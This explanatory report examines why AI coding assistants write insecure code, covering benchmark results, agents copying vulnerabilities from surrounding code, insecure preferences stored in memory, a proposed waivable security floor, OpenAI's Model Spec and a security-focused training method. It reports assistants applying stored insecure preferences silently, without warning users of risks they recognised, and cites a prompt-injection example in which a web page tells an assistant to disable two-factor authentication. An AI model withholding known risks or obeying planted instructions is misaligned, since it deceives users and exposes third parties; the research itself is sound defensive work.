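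Adding security also took the freelancers time, a median of about three hours when the researchers asked for it afterwards. At the lower rate of pay, 35% of developers accepted the job when its description asked for secure storage, compared with 67% when it didn't. A coding assistant could write the same protection in seconds, so the extra time may matter much less now.

These experiments had people write code rather than choose between completions. But if developers don't think about protecting passwords during hours of work on a registration page, they are unlikely to think of it while comparing two completions. That supports the lower thresholds calculated above for raters who seldom consider security.

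### How secure AI-written code is now

Recent estimates of the share of AI-written programs that are insecure range from about one in eight to three in four, mainly because researchers chose very different tasks.

Wu and colleagues chose hard tasks. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the surrounding code, which could be a function, whole files or a larger part of the project. Six AI agents then had to write the missing code from descriptions that never mentioned security. They produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. Every task centres on a place where a developer had already made a security mistake, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary AI-written code is insecure.

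*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code in 86.7% of attempts on a different set of 48 tasks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56%, almost the same as a year earlier. GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%. Veracode sells tools that find and fix security flaws, and it tested models on their own rather than as agents. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven mostly older models on 500 prompts and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the answers on average.

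Published code looks better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of 7,703 GitHub files whose developers attributed them to AI tools found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of the Python files, the highest rate among the languages covered. That figure excludes flaws that automated tools can't detect, but it also includes plenty of code in which security hardly matters.

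These rates don't show that developers' preferences are to blame. Assistants learn from public code, which contains many vulnerabilities, long before anyone compares their answers. Security experts who worked with Wu and colleagues read 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other model. Rewarding agents for passing tests is another likely cause, because ordinary tests check only whether the code works.

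Like the freelancers, the agents wrote more secure code when asked to. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task telling the agent to make the code secure. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, while the share of working code barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. At least three of these models can therefore write more secure code than they do by default. We would expect this if their training had rewarded security too little, whether the rewards came from people, LLM judges or tests.

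### Agents copy the vulnerabilities around them

Agents tend to write more insecure code when a project already contains some. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the existing code.

In one experiment, a coding agent had to write a new web application in a folder that already held others it didn't need for the task. Compared with having no other applications in the folder, the share of new applications that both worked and were secure was 3.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing ones were insecure, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

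The effect was much larger when the agent had to read the surrounding code. For 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, the researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. Across five models, the success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers chose code with close parallels elsewhere in the project, so the effect on an average task is probably smaller.

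When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choice, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project.

Fitting an assistant to the repository works well for style, but it can also lead the assistant to copy insecure code. Telling agents to follow the existing structure and style made the web applications more secure when the neighbouring code was secure and less secure when it wasn't. For GLM-5.3, this instruction doubled the loss from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 points. Telling agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, and the agents also benefited less from good examples.

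Sun and colleagues warn that projects could become less and less secure as agents add to them. Their own numbers suggest that the decline would level off. As a rough illustration, take GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the C and C++ tasks, count every failure as insecure code, and assume that its success rate rises in a straight line with the share s of similar code that is secure. If its output gradually replaces the old code, the project settles where

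s = 0.42 + 0.49 × s

which gives s = 0.82. A project that starts out fully secure would decline until 18% of such code was insecure. With only secure examples to copy, the figure would be 9%, so copying doubles the problem without making it grow forever. A project that starts out fully insecure would improve to the same 82%.

There is much less evidence about how insecure code affects later raters. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research showing that developers trust AI-written code too much and rate it as more secure than human-written code. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers assigned to use Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than the other participants. These findings make it plausible that common insecure patterns start to look normal, but neither study measured whether seeing them changes which program people prefer.

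### Following the whole loop

No published study seems to have followed the full cycle from developers' votes to a trained assistant, to deployed code, and back to new votes. Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first empirical test of whether agents spread existing vulnerabilities into new code, but they planted the initial insecure code themselves. Studies of raters end once the labels are collected, and studies of vulnerability rates can't show how much of the problem came from preference tuning.

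The missing step, whether training on majority votes makes a model write more vulnerable code, would not be very hard to test. Researchers could collect ordinary votes on pairs of working programs, one of which has a known vulnerability, without mentioning security to the voters. They would train one copy of a model on those votes and another on the same pairs after correcting every label that favoured the vulnerable program. If the first copy wrote more vulnerable code than both the second copy and the original model, majority preferences would be part of the cause. If it wrote no more than the original model, the flaws would have to come from somewhere else, most likely the public code the model learned from.

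To test the rest of the loop, the researchers could let each copy extend the same set of projects for several rounds, with developers voting on its work after each round. The simple calculation above predicts that the share of insecure code would level off. The share could keep rising if developers' standards also slipped, or if the lab retrained the model on the new votes.

### Correcting the majority

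A lab could use a model to choose between programs that differ in security, and use developers' votes for everything else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, would have picked the vulnerable program in only four of the 207 pairs in CodePrefBench.

Much smaller models can learn to do this too. CodeFavor, the training method that Liu and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark, gets some of its training pairs by having a large model rewrite programmers' changes to public code as a worse and a better version. It gets the rest by having a large model criticize and improve a small model's programs. After this training, Gemma 2 9B scored 92% to 97% on the security pairs, depending on whether it gave only a verdict or explained its reasoning first. Before the training, it scored 52.7% because it called most pairs equal.

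A model that compares programs for security needs to be told that security is the criterion. When the researchers left the criterion blank, the security score of one small CodeFavor model fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and that of another fell from 91.8% to 73.9%. A lab that asks a model only which program is better may therefore reintroduce some of the security misjudgments it wanted to fix.

Asking developers a separate question about security, with "no difference" and "can't tell" among the answers, would also help. A lab could then discard the labels that got either of those answers, or send the pairs to a specialist. The developers in CodePrefBench were usually right when they had an opinion, and the harm comes from counting their ties as votes.

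Checks can also catch insecure code after the assistant has written it. Static checkers find many common flaws before code goes live, and fixing a flaw removes an example that the next agent might copy. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes SecGent, a method that produced working and secure code in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code when instructed to write secure code. Labs can also train for security directly, using pairs of code samples that differ mainly in that one contains a flaw.

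All of these corrections work best on flaws that are visible in the code. A static checker can find the vulnerabilities in CodePrefBench, which probably explains why models scored so well on them. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested missed about 30% of their own memory errors on review. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the six agents together avoided memory errors in 34% of attempts but avoided revealing private information in less than 1%. That rate stayed low even with the reminder about security. To prevent such a leak, an assistant has to know which data the program's users are allowed to see. If neither the request nor the project contains that information, a better judge can't supply it, and the assistant has to ask.

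## When a developer prefers the less secure option

If an assistant asks, the developer may say they prefer the less secure version, perhaps because it is easier to debug. Sometimes the assistant already has an answer from an earlier session, since many assistants save what users tell them and apply it later. A remark the developer makes while debugging can then affect code they request months later for a different purpose.

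### Insecure preferences in memory

In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such stored preferences affect ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok. They used 100 Python tasks and 94 tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript, each prone to a known type of vulnerability. For each task, they took the insecure feature of a flawed solution and asked the assistant to remember that the user preferred it "for ease of debugging". One such preference was for picking session IDs, which identify logged-in visitors, at random from 1 to 100, a range an attacker could try in seconds.

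The researchers then gave the assistant the task three times in separate sessions, deleted the memory and moved on to the next task. For comparison, they ran every task with memory switched off.

In one example, researchers asked ChatGPT to encrypt some text. Without a stored preference, it used a reasonably safe mode called CBC with a random starting value, and explained the security choices. After it had stored a preference for using ECB mode to make debugging easier, it used ECB and gave no warning, even though the request didn't mention debugging. ECB encrypts each block of text separately, so identical blocks give identical output and an observer can see where the text repeats.

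The table shows average vulnerability rates for two of the five languages.

| Assistant | Python, no memory | Python, insecure preference stored | JavaScript, no memory | JavaScript, insecure preference stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59.5% | 73.3% | 49.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemini | 62.7% | 74.0% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen | 61.4% | 64.1% | 59.4% | 91.3% |
| Grok | 64.0% | 68.7% | 51.2% | 91.3% |

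The vulnerability rate rose for every assistant in every language, by between 2.7 percentage points (Qwen in Python) and 50.3 points (Qwen in Go). Each rate averages the chances of finding a vulnerability in one answer, in at least one of two answers, and in at least one of three, so it is higher than the share of individual answers that were vulnerable.

Stored preferences also led to new types of vulnerability. The Python tasks cover 45 types, and each assistant produced 31 of them without memory and between 36 and 39 with it. Most of the new types involved encryption or secure connections.

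These increases are much larger than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote each memory to match the flaw its task tends to produce, and most real preferences have no bearing on most requests. The ChatGPT and Gemini results also come from models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers tested in July and August 2025. They tested Qwen and Grok in spring 2026.

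Whether using the insecure method counts as a failure is debatable, because the user had asked for it. An assistant that ignored its memory altogether would therefore have scored better on security. But the stored preference included its purpose, easier debugging, and the assistants often applied it to code that had nothing to do with debugging.

### Warnings depend on where the preference appears

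Chen and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT and Gemini warned about the vulnerable Python code they wrote. The researchers compared a preference stored in memory with the same preference stated in the current request. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how often the user got vulnerable code without a warning.

| Assistant | Where the preference was | Answers with a vulnerability | Vulnerable answers with a warning | All answers that were vulnerable and had no warning |
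|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nowhere | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41% |
| ChatGPT | Memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46% |
| ChatGPT | Current request | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20% |
| Gemini | Nowhere | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47% |
| Gemini | Memory | 70.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Gemini | Current request | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26% |

ChatGPT warned about 67.4% of its vulnerable answers when the developer's preference for an insecure method was in the request, but only 27.6% when it came from memory. It wrote vulnerable code about equally often in both cases. The models could evidently identify and explain many of these risks, but they usually warned about them only when the user had just mentioned the insecure method.

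The assistants also rarely told users that a stored preference was involved: ChatGPT mentioned it in 2.3% of answers and Gemini in 10.3%. When the preference was in the request itself, both mentioned it in more than half of their answers. A developer who gets ECB encryption without an explanation has little reason to suspect that an old preference was involved.

The warning rate is a share of vulnerable answers, so it needn't rise when such answers become more common, though it did rise slightly. The vulnerability rate rose by more points, but this doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that memory weakens the tendency to warn. The difference between memory and the current request is better evidence of a problem.

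In one case, ChatGPT handled a stored preference well. The user preferred to compare message signatures with Python's ordinary `==`, which can stop at the first character that differs. An attacker who times many attempts can sometimes work out how much of a forged signature is correct. ChatGPT instead used a function designed to prevent this. In a comment, it mentioned the user's preference and strongly recommended the safer function for production code.

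### Replacing or blocking a stored preference

Users may find it hard to remove an insecure preference from an assistant's memory by talking to it. Chen and colleagues told ChatGPT and Gemini that the user preferred *not* to use a particular insecure function. ChatGPT replaced the old entry every time, while Gemini always kept it and stored the new preference beside it. Even so, Gemini's code then became about as secure as it was without memory.

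In both assistants, storing a preference for a different insecure function never replaced the original preference. The researchers count this as a failed update, but keeping both seems correct, since someone can prefer both functions. Adding up to 14 harmless preferences, such as one for short functions, didn't reduce the effect of the insecure one. ChatGPT's average vulnerability rate stayed between 73% and 74%.

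The researchers tried three remedies on the tasks where the assistant had written vulnerable code only when the insecure preference was stored (29 tasks for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini). They added a sentence to each request telling the assistant to consider security risks and write secure code, or stored that sentence as another memory. The table shows the change from storing only the insecure preference.

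| Assistant | Where the security reminder was | Change in vulnerability rate | Change in functional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Request | −24.4 points | −15.9 points |
| ChatGPT | Memory | −31.6 points | −12.3 points |
| Gemini | Request | −33.6 points | −6.0 points |
| Gemini | Memory | −19.7 points | +1.2 points |

The reminder helped in every case but often made the code less likely to work. In one answer, ChatGPT added an unrequested list of permitted software packages, and the program then rejected valid input. A general instruction to be secure doesn't specify which risk matters, so the assistant can add protection in the wrong place.

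For the third remedy, a language model checked each preference before the assistant stored it. It caught all 29 risky entries for ChatGPT and all 28 for Gemini, in 1.5 to 2.9 seconds per entry. But the test contained no harmless entries, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored just as well. The researchers could have tested it on the harmless preferences from their other experiment. Blocking insecure preferences also doesn't prevent the vulnerabilities that assistants produce without them, which appeared in more than half of the Python answers.

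A filter might work better if it narrowed preferences instead of rejecting them. It could change "Prefers ECB for debugging" to "may use ECB in test code for this project". Chen and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a separate memory for each project and telling users which entries the assistant has used.

### The argument for a security floor

All of these remedies assume that the assistant shouldn't simply follow a developer's insecure preference. This assumption needs an argument, because on other matters it is usually right to give developers the code they prefer.

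People's preferences carry the most weight when they bear the consequences themselves. If a developer wants short variable names in a script that only they will read, they get both the benefit and any later confusion. Much of the harm from a vulnerability falls on other people, so the developer's preference can't settle the matter by itself. If a website creates predictable password-reset tokens, for example, its members may lose their accounts even though they had no say in the code.

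This supports a security floor, a minimum level that the assistant keeps by default, whatever style the user prefers. For the password-reset function, the floor would require an unpredictable token but leave names, comments and length to the developer.

The argument doesn't give the assistant authority over the developer, who often knows more about the situation. The program may run on a computer with no network connection, or its data may already be public. The developer's preference alone doesn't justify less protection, but such facts can, because they change who could suffer harm.

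The minimum security standard that the assistant insists on also has to be fairly low. Competent engineers agree that password reset tokens should be unpredictable, but they disagree about how long a reset link should last. If the assistant enforced every recommendation in a security guide, it would be imposing its own preferences in the name of protecting others, and developers would soon look for ways to turn it off.

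A security floor would be useful even though anyone who really wants insecure code can type the line themselves. Most of the benefit would come from people who, like the raters in the previous section, usually don't notice when code is insecure. Most of them would lose nothing if the assistant quietly made it secure.

### Scripts, lessons and old systems

A throwaway script often puts nobody at risk except the developer who wrote it. A script that renames the developer's own holiday photos doesn't need the defenses of a public website, and Python's `random` module is fine for choosing which photo to show. The assistant should look at what the code does rather than ban certain functions. But some throwaway scripts can harm other people. A ten-line script that uploads customer records with certificate checking turned off can expose those records even if it runs only once.

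A teaching example may need to be vulnerable. A lecturer who wants to show how attackers predict tokens needs code that produces predictable ones. The assistant should write the insecure code and label it as insecure. The Stack Overflow studies showed that people copy examples, so a comment inside the code is more useful than a warning in the chat, which readers of a copied example won't see.

Old systems create a harder conflict. Suppose a hospital has a machine that accepts only an outdated form of encryption, and replacing it will take two years. A developer who asks for that encryption does so out of necessity rather than preference. If the assistant insists on the modern version, the machine will stop communicating, and staff may start carrying unencrypted files on memory sticks. The assistant should require the most secure option that works. Here, it can use the old encryption for that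 one machine, keep modern encryption everywhere else and record the reason in the code.

Unreadable code is a hard case for this argument because it burdens other people too. A maintainer may spend days deciphering a colleague's clever one-line functions. If harm to others limits what a developer may choose, it seems that the assistant should also require a minimum level of readability.

Coding assistants should protect maintainers from a developer's preferences to some extent, which is why a repository's style rules should take priority over a contributor's taste in shared code. But maintainers can usually see the code they are getting, and they can reject it in review, agree on a rule or rewrite it later. A website's members can't inspect its token generator, and if a weak one lets someone steal their messages, changing the code afterward won't recover them. Disagreements about readability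 are also more often matters of taste than disagreements about security are, so enforcing a minimum standard of readability would mean favoring one side's taste.

Readability and security overlap when code is so tangled that reviewers can't tell whether it is secure. An assistant working on payment code therefore has good reason to avoid a clever expression that it would write in a game.

### Four responses to the same request

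Suppose a developer once told the assistant, "For reset tokens, I prefer `random`, because I can seed it." Seeding a generator makes it produce the same numbers every time, which is convenient when a test compares a reset link with an expected one. Python's `secrets` module can't be seeded. The developer now asks for a password-reset function for a live website, written in the short style they like.

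The assistant could comply, comply and warn, ask first, or keep the security floor unless the developer explicitly releases it.

| Policy | Tokens on the website if the developer reads no messages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Predictable | Nobody learns about the flaw |
| Comply and warn | Predictable | Someone has to read the warning and act on it |
| Ask first | None, because the work stops | The question interrupts the developer, who may approve out of habit |
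| Keep the floor unless released | Unpredictable | The assistant may block a legitimate need |

Complying is the least intrusive policy, but it is the worst one here because the assistant would be treating a preference about testing as a decision about a live website. The developer may not even remember expressing that preference.

A warning gives the developer a chance to reconsider. It suits a chat where someone reads every answer, but an autocomplete suggestion has little room for one, and an agent that changes forty files may bury it in a long report. The people put at risk by the insecure code won't see the warning at all. Chen and colleagues counted warnings but didn't test whether anyone acted on them, so we can't infer even from ChatGPT's 67.4% how much vulnerable code would have reached users.

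Asking makes sense when the answer would change the code and the assistant can't find it in the project. In the hospital example, "Does any other equipment use this connection?" is a good question. For the reset function, the assistant already knows that the website is live, and secure tokens have no real drawback, so asking would waste the developer's time. An agent working overnight might also sit idle until morning, waiting for an answer it hardly needed.

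Keeping the floor works best in this case, particularly if the assistant also deals with the reason behind the preference:

```python
def reset_link(user, t=None):
    t = t or secrets.token_hex(16)
    save_reset(user, t, hours=24)
    return f"{BASE_URL}/reset?t={t}"
```

The live website calls `reset_link(user)` and gets an unpredictable token. A test can call `reset_link(user, t="test-token")` and always get the same link. The function is still short, has no comments and uses the name `t`. The assistant can explain in one sentence why it used `secrets` and how tests can supply their own tokens.

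Sometimes no solution will meet both the developer's preference and the minimum security standard, so developers need a way to waive that standard. A waiver should name the protection and where it doesn't apply, as in "use the seeded generator in this demo". "Keep it short" doesn't count as a waiver, because it isn't about security. A preference from another project doesn't count either, since the developer may not know that the assistant is using it. For the same reason, a waiver should apply only to the task or project it was given for.

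If the developer understands the risk and still wants predictable tokens on the live website, the policy leaves members exposed to a risk they haven't agreed to. But the assistant can't check every claim about a system, and a tool that refused whenever it disagreed would be hard to work with. A reasonable compromise is to follow the explicit instruction in most cases and mark the exception in the code, where a reviewer will see it. An employer that wants a firmer rule can forbid certain exceptions in the repository and have an automatic check reject them. Refusal makes more sense when the developer wants to harm the members, for instance by adding a backdoor to their accounts.

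### What OpenAI's rules imply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its other system-level rules, the company that built the product, the user, and finally guidelines that context can change. (OpenAI calls whoever builds a product on its models a "developer". A programmer using a finished coding assistant is normally a "user".)

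A guideline is a default that a hint, such as something in the user's history, can override, while a user-level default changes only when someone gives an explicit instruction. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization may never override anything above the guideline level.

The rule against misleading users is a user-level default. Under this rule, the assistant shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and it should be open about consequences that might surprise a reasonable user. So a stored preference for ECB may affect which code the assistant writes, but the assistant should still mention a risk it knows about. The answers in the memory experiment that didn't mention the flaw therefore look like failures whenever the model had recognized it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow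 the document.

The assistant should also consider the likely goals and preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction. If a developer asks for a reset link without mentioning tokens, the assistant has reason to make them unpredictable, since the website's members would obviously want that. It is less clear that third parties' interests can outweigh an explicit instruction that breaks no higher rule. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely object but respects the user's final decision.

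The rules are therefore consistent with a minimum security standard that users can waive, and with the assistant complying while warning the user. Under these rules, the assistant should generally ask first when a mistake could be harmful or hard to undo. In one example, a company's internal web page contains instructions for the assistant to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The assistant should point out the suspicious instructions and ask for confirmation before changing anything. But OpenAI cautions that asking about trivial actions could train users to confirm every request automatically.

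In another example, a user asks the assistant to add type annotations to a function that is supposed to find the smallest number in a list but returns zero if all the numbers are positive. In a chat, the assistant should add the annotations and mention the bug without fixing it. If the request comes from an automated system that needs only code, the assistant should neither fix nor mention the bug.

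For the short reset function, this would mean leaving `random` in place when someone asks only for type annotations. That seems right in a chat, because rewriting unrelated code can cause surprises and the developer still learns about the flaw. Silence is harder to defend when the flaw could expose other people's accounts. A coding agent can usually report the problem outside the file, and a company that builds an automated system should give the agent a place to report it. The minimum security standard can be stricter for code the assistant writes than for code it only edits.

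OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither change obviously settles how much weight an assistant should give a developer's preference for less secure code.

### Training security separately from style

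An assistant can more easily maintain a minimum standard of security if its training separates security from style. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) presents localized preference optimization (LPO), which concentrates the training signal on the parts of a program that make it secure or insecure.

The researchers first created about 10,000 pairs of Python programs. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of known vulnerabilities and had it write an insecure program, a secure version and an explanation of the difference. Static checkers still found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. After GPT-4o revised them once using the checkers' reports, the share fell to 12.7%. Three rounds of revision reduced it to 9.4% but made the code overcomplicated, so the researchers used only one.

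They then trained small models to write the explanation followed by the secure program. LPO came next. For each pair, a program compares the two versions and marks the pieces of text, or tokens, that differ. Suppose both are the short reset function and only the token line changes:

```python
t = secrets.token_hex(16)                  # secure
t = f"{random.getrandbits(128):032x}"      # insecure
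```

LPO marks what follows `t =`. Write S⁺ for the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the marked tokens in the secure program, and S⁻ for the same sum in the insecure one. If the programs contain n⁺ and n⁻ tokens, the method calculates

Δ = β · (S⁺/n⁺ − S⁻/n⁻)

and then minimizes

loss = −ln σ(Δ − γ) − α · R

σ is the same function as in DPO, β sets the scale of the comparison, and γ is the target margin in favor of the secure answer. R is the sum of the log probabilities of the unmarked tokens in the secure answer, and α sets its weight. Unlike DPO, LPO doesn't use a reference copy of the model.

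The first part of the loss teaches the model to prefer `secrets` to `random` in this position. The second part keeps it imitating the rest of the secure answer. Without it, the models wrote code that was incoherent or wouldn't parse, which the checkers could wrongly pass as secure. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports that, in models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, LPO reduced security problems by 19% to 40% on four tests and improved code quality by 3% to 10% on two others.

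The security results call for some caution because static checkers both helped create the training data and measured security. A model can learn to avoid the patterns those tools detect without getting equally good at avoiding other flaws. One of the four security tests also came from the same collection as the training pairs.

LPO can separate security from style only if the two programs in each training pair share a style, because it treats every difference between them as relevant to security. If the researchers trained a model with LPO on the short and long reset functions from the first section, LPO would mark the comments and variable names along with the token generator, and the model would learn to prefer all of them. A lab would need pairs in many styles, with the programs in each pair differing only in the flaw. For example, it could pair short secure code with short insecure code,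 and heavily commented secure code with heavily commented insecure code.

The second part of the loss can also teach style, since it rewards imitation of the unmarked text, which came from GPT-4o in this dataset. A lab could reduce the effect by starting with code from many developers and changing only the insecure lines. It could then leave comments, names and length to the repository's instructions or the developer's preferences.

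Finally, the researchers warn that this kind of training may lead a model to avoid a risky function even when the task requires it. If every training pair rewards the modern method, the model may refuse to write code that connects to the hospital's old machine, or it may spoil the lecturer's demonstration. The data should therefore include requests where the developer explicitly waives the security floor for a good reason, with the insecure method as the preferred answer. It should also include similar requests where the only reason for the insecure method is a taste for short code or a stored debugging preference, with the secure method preferred. The model could then learn to tell a waiver from a matter of style.
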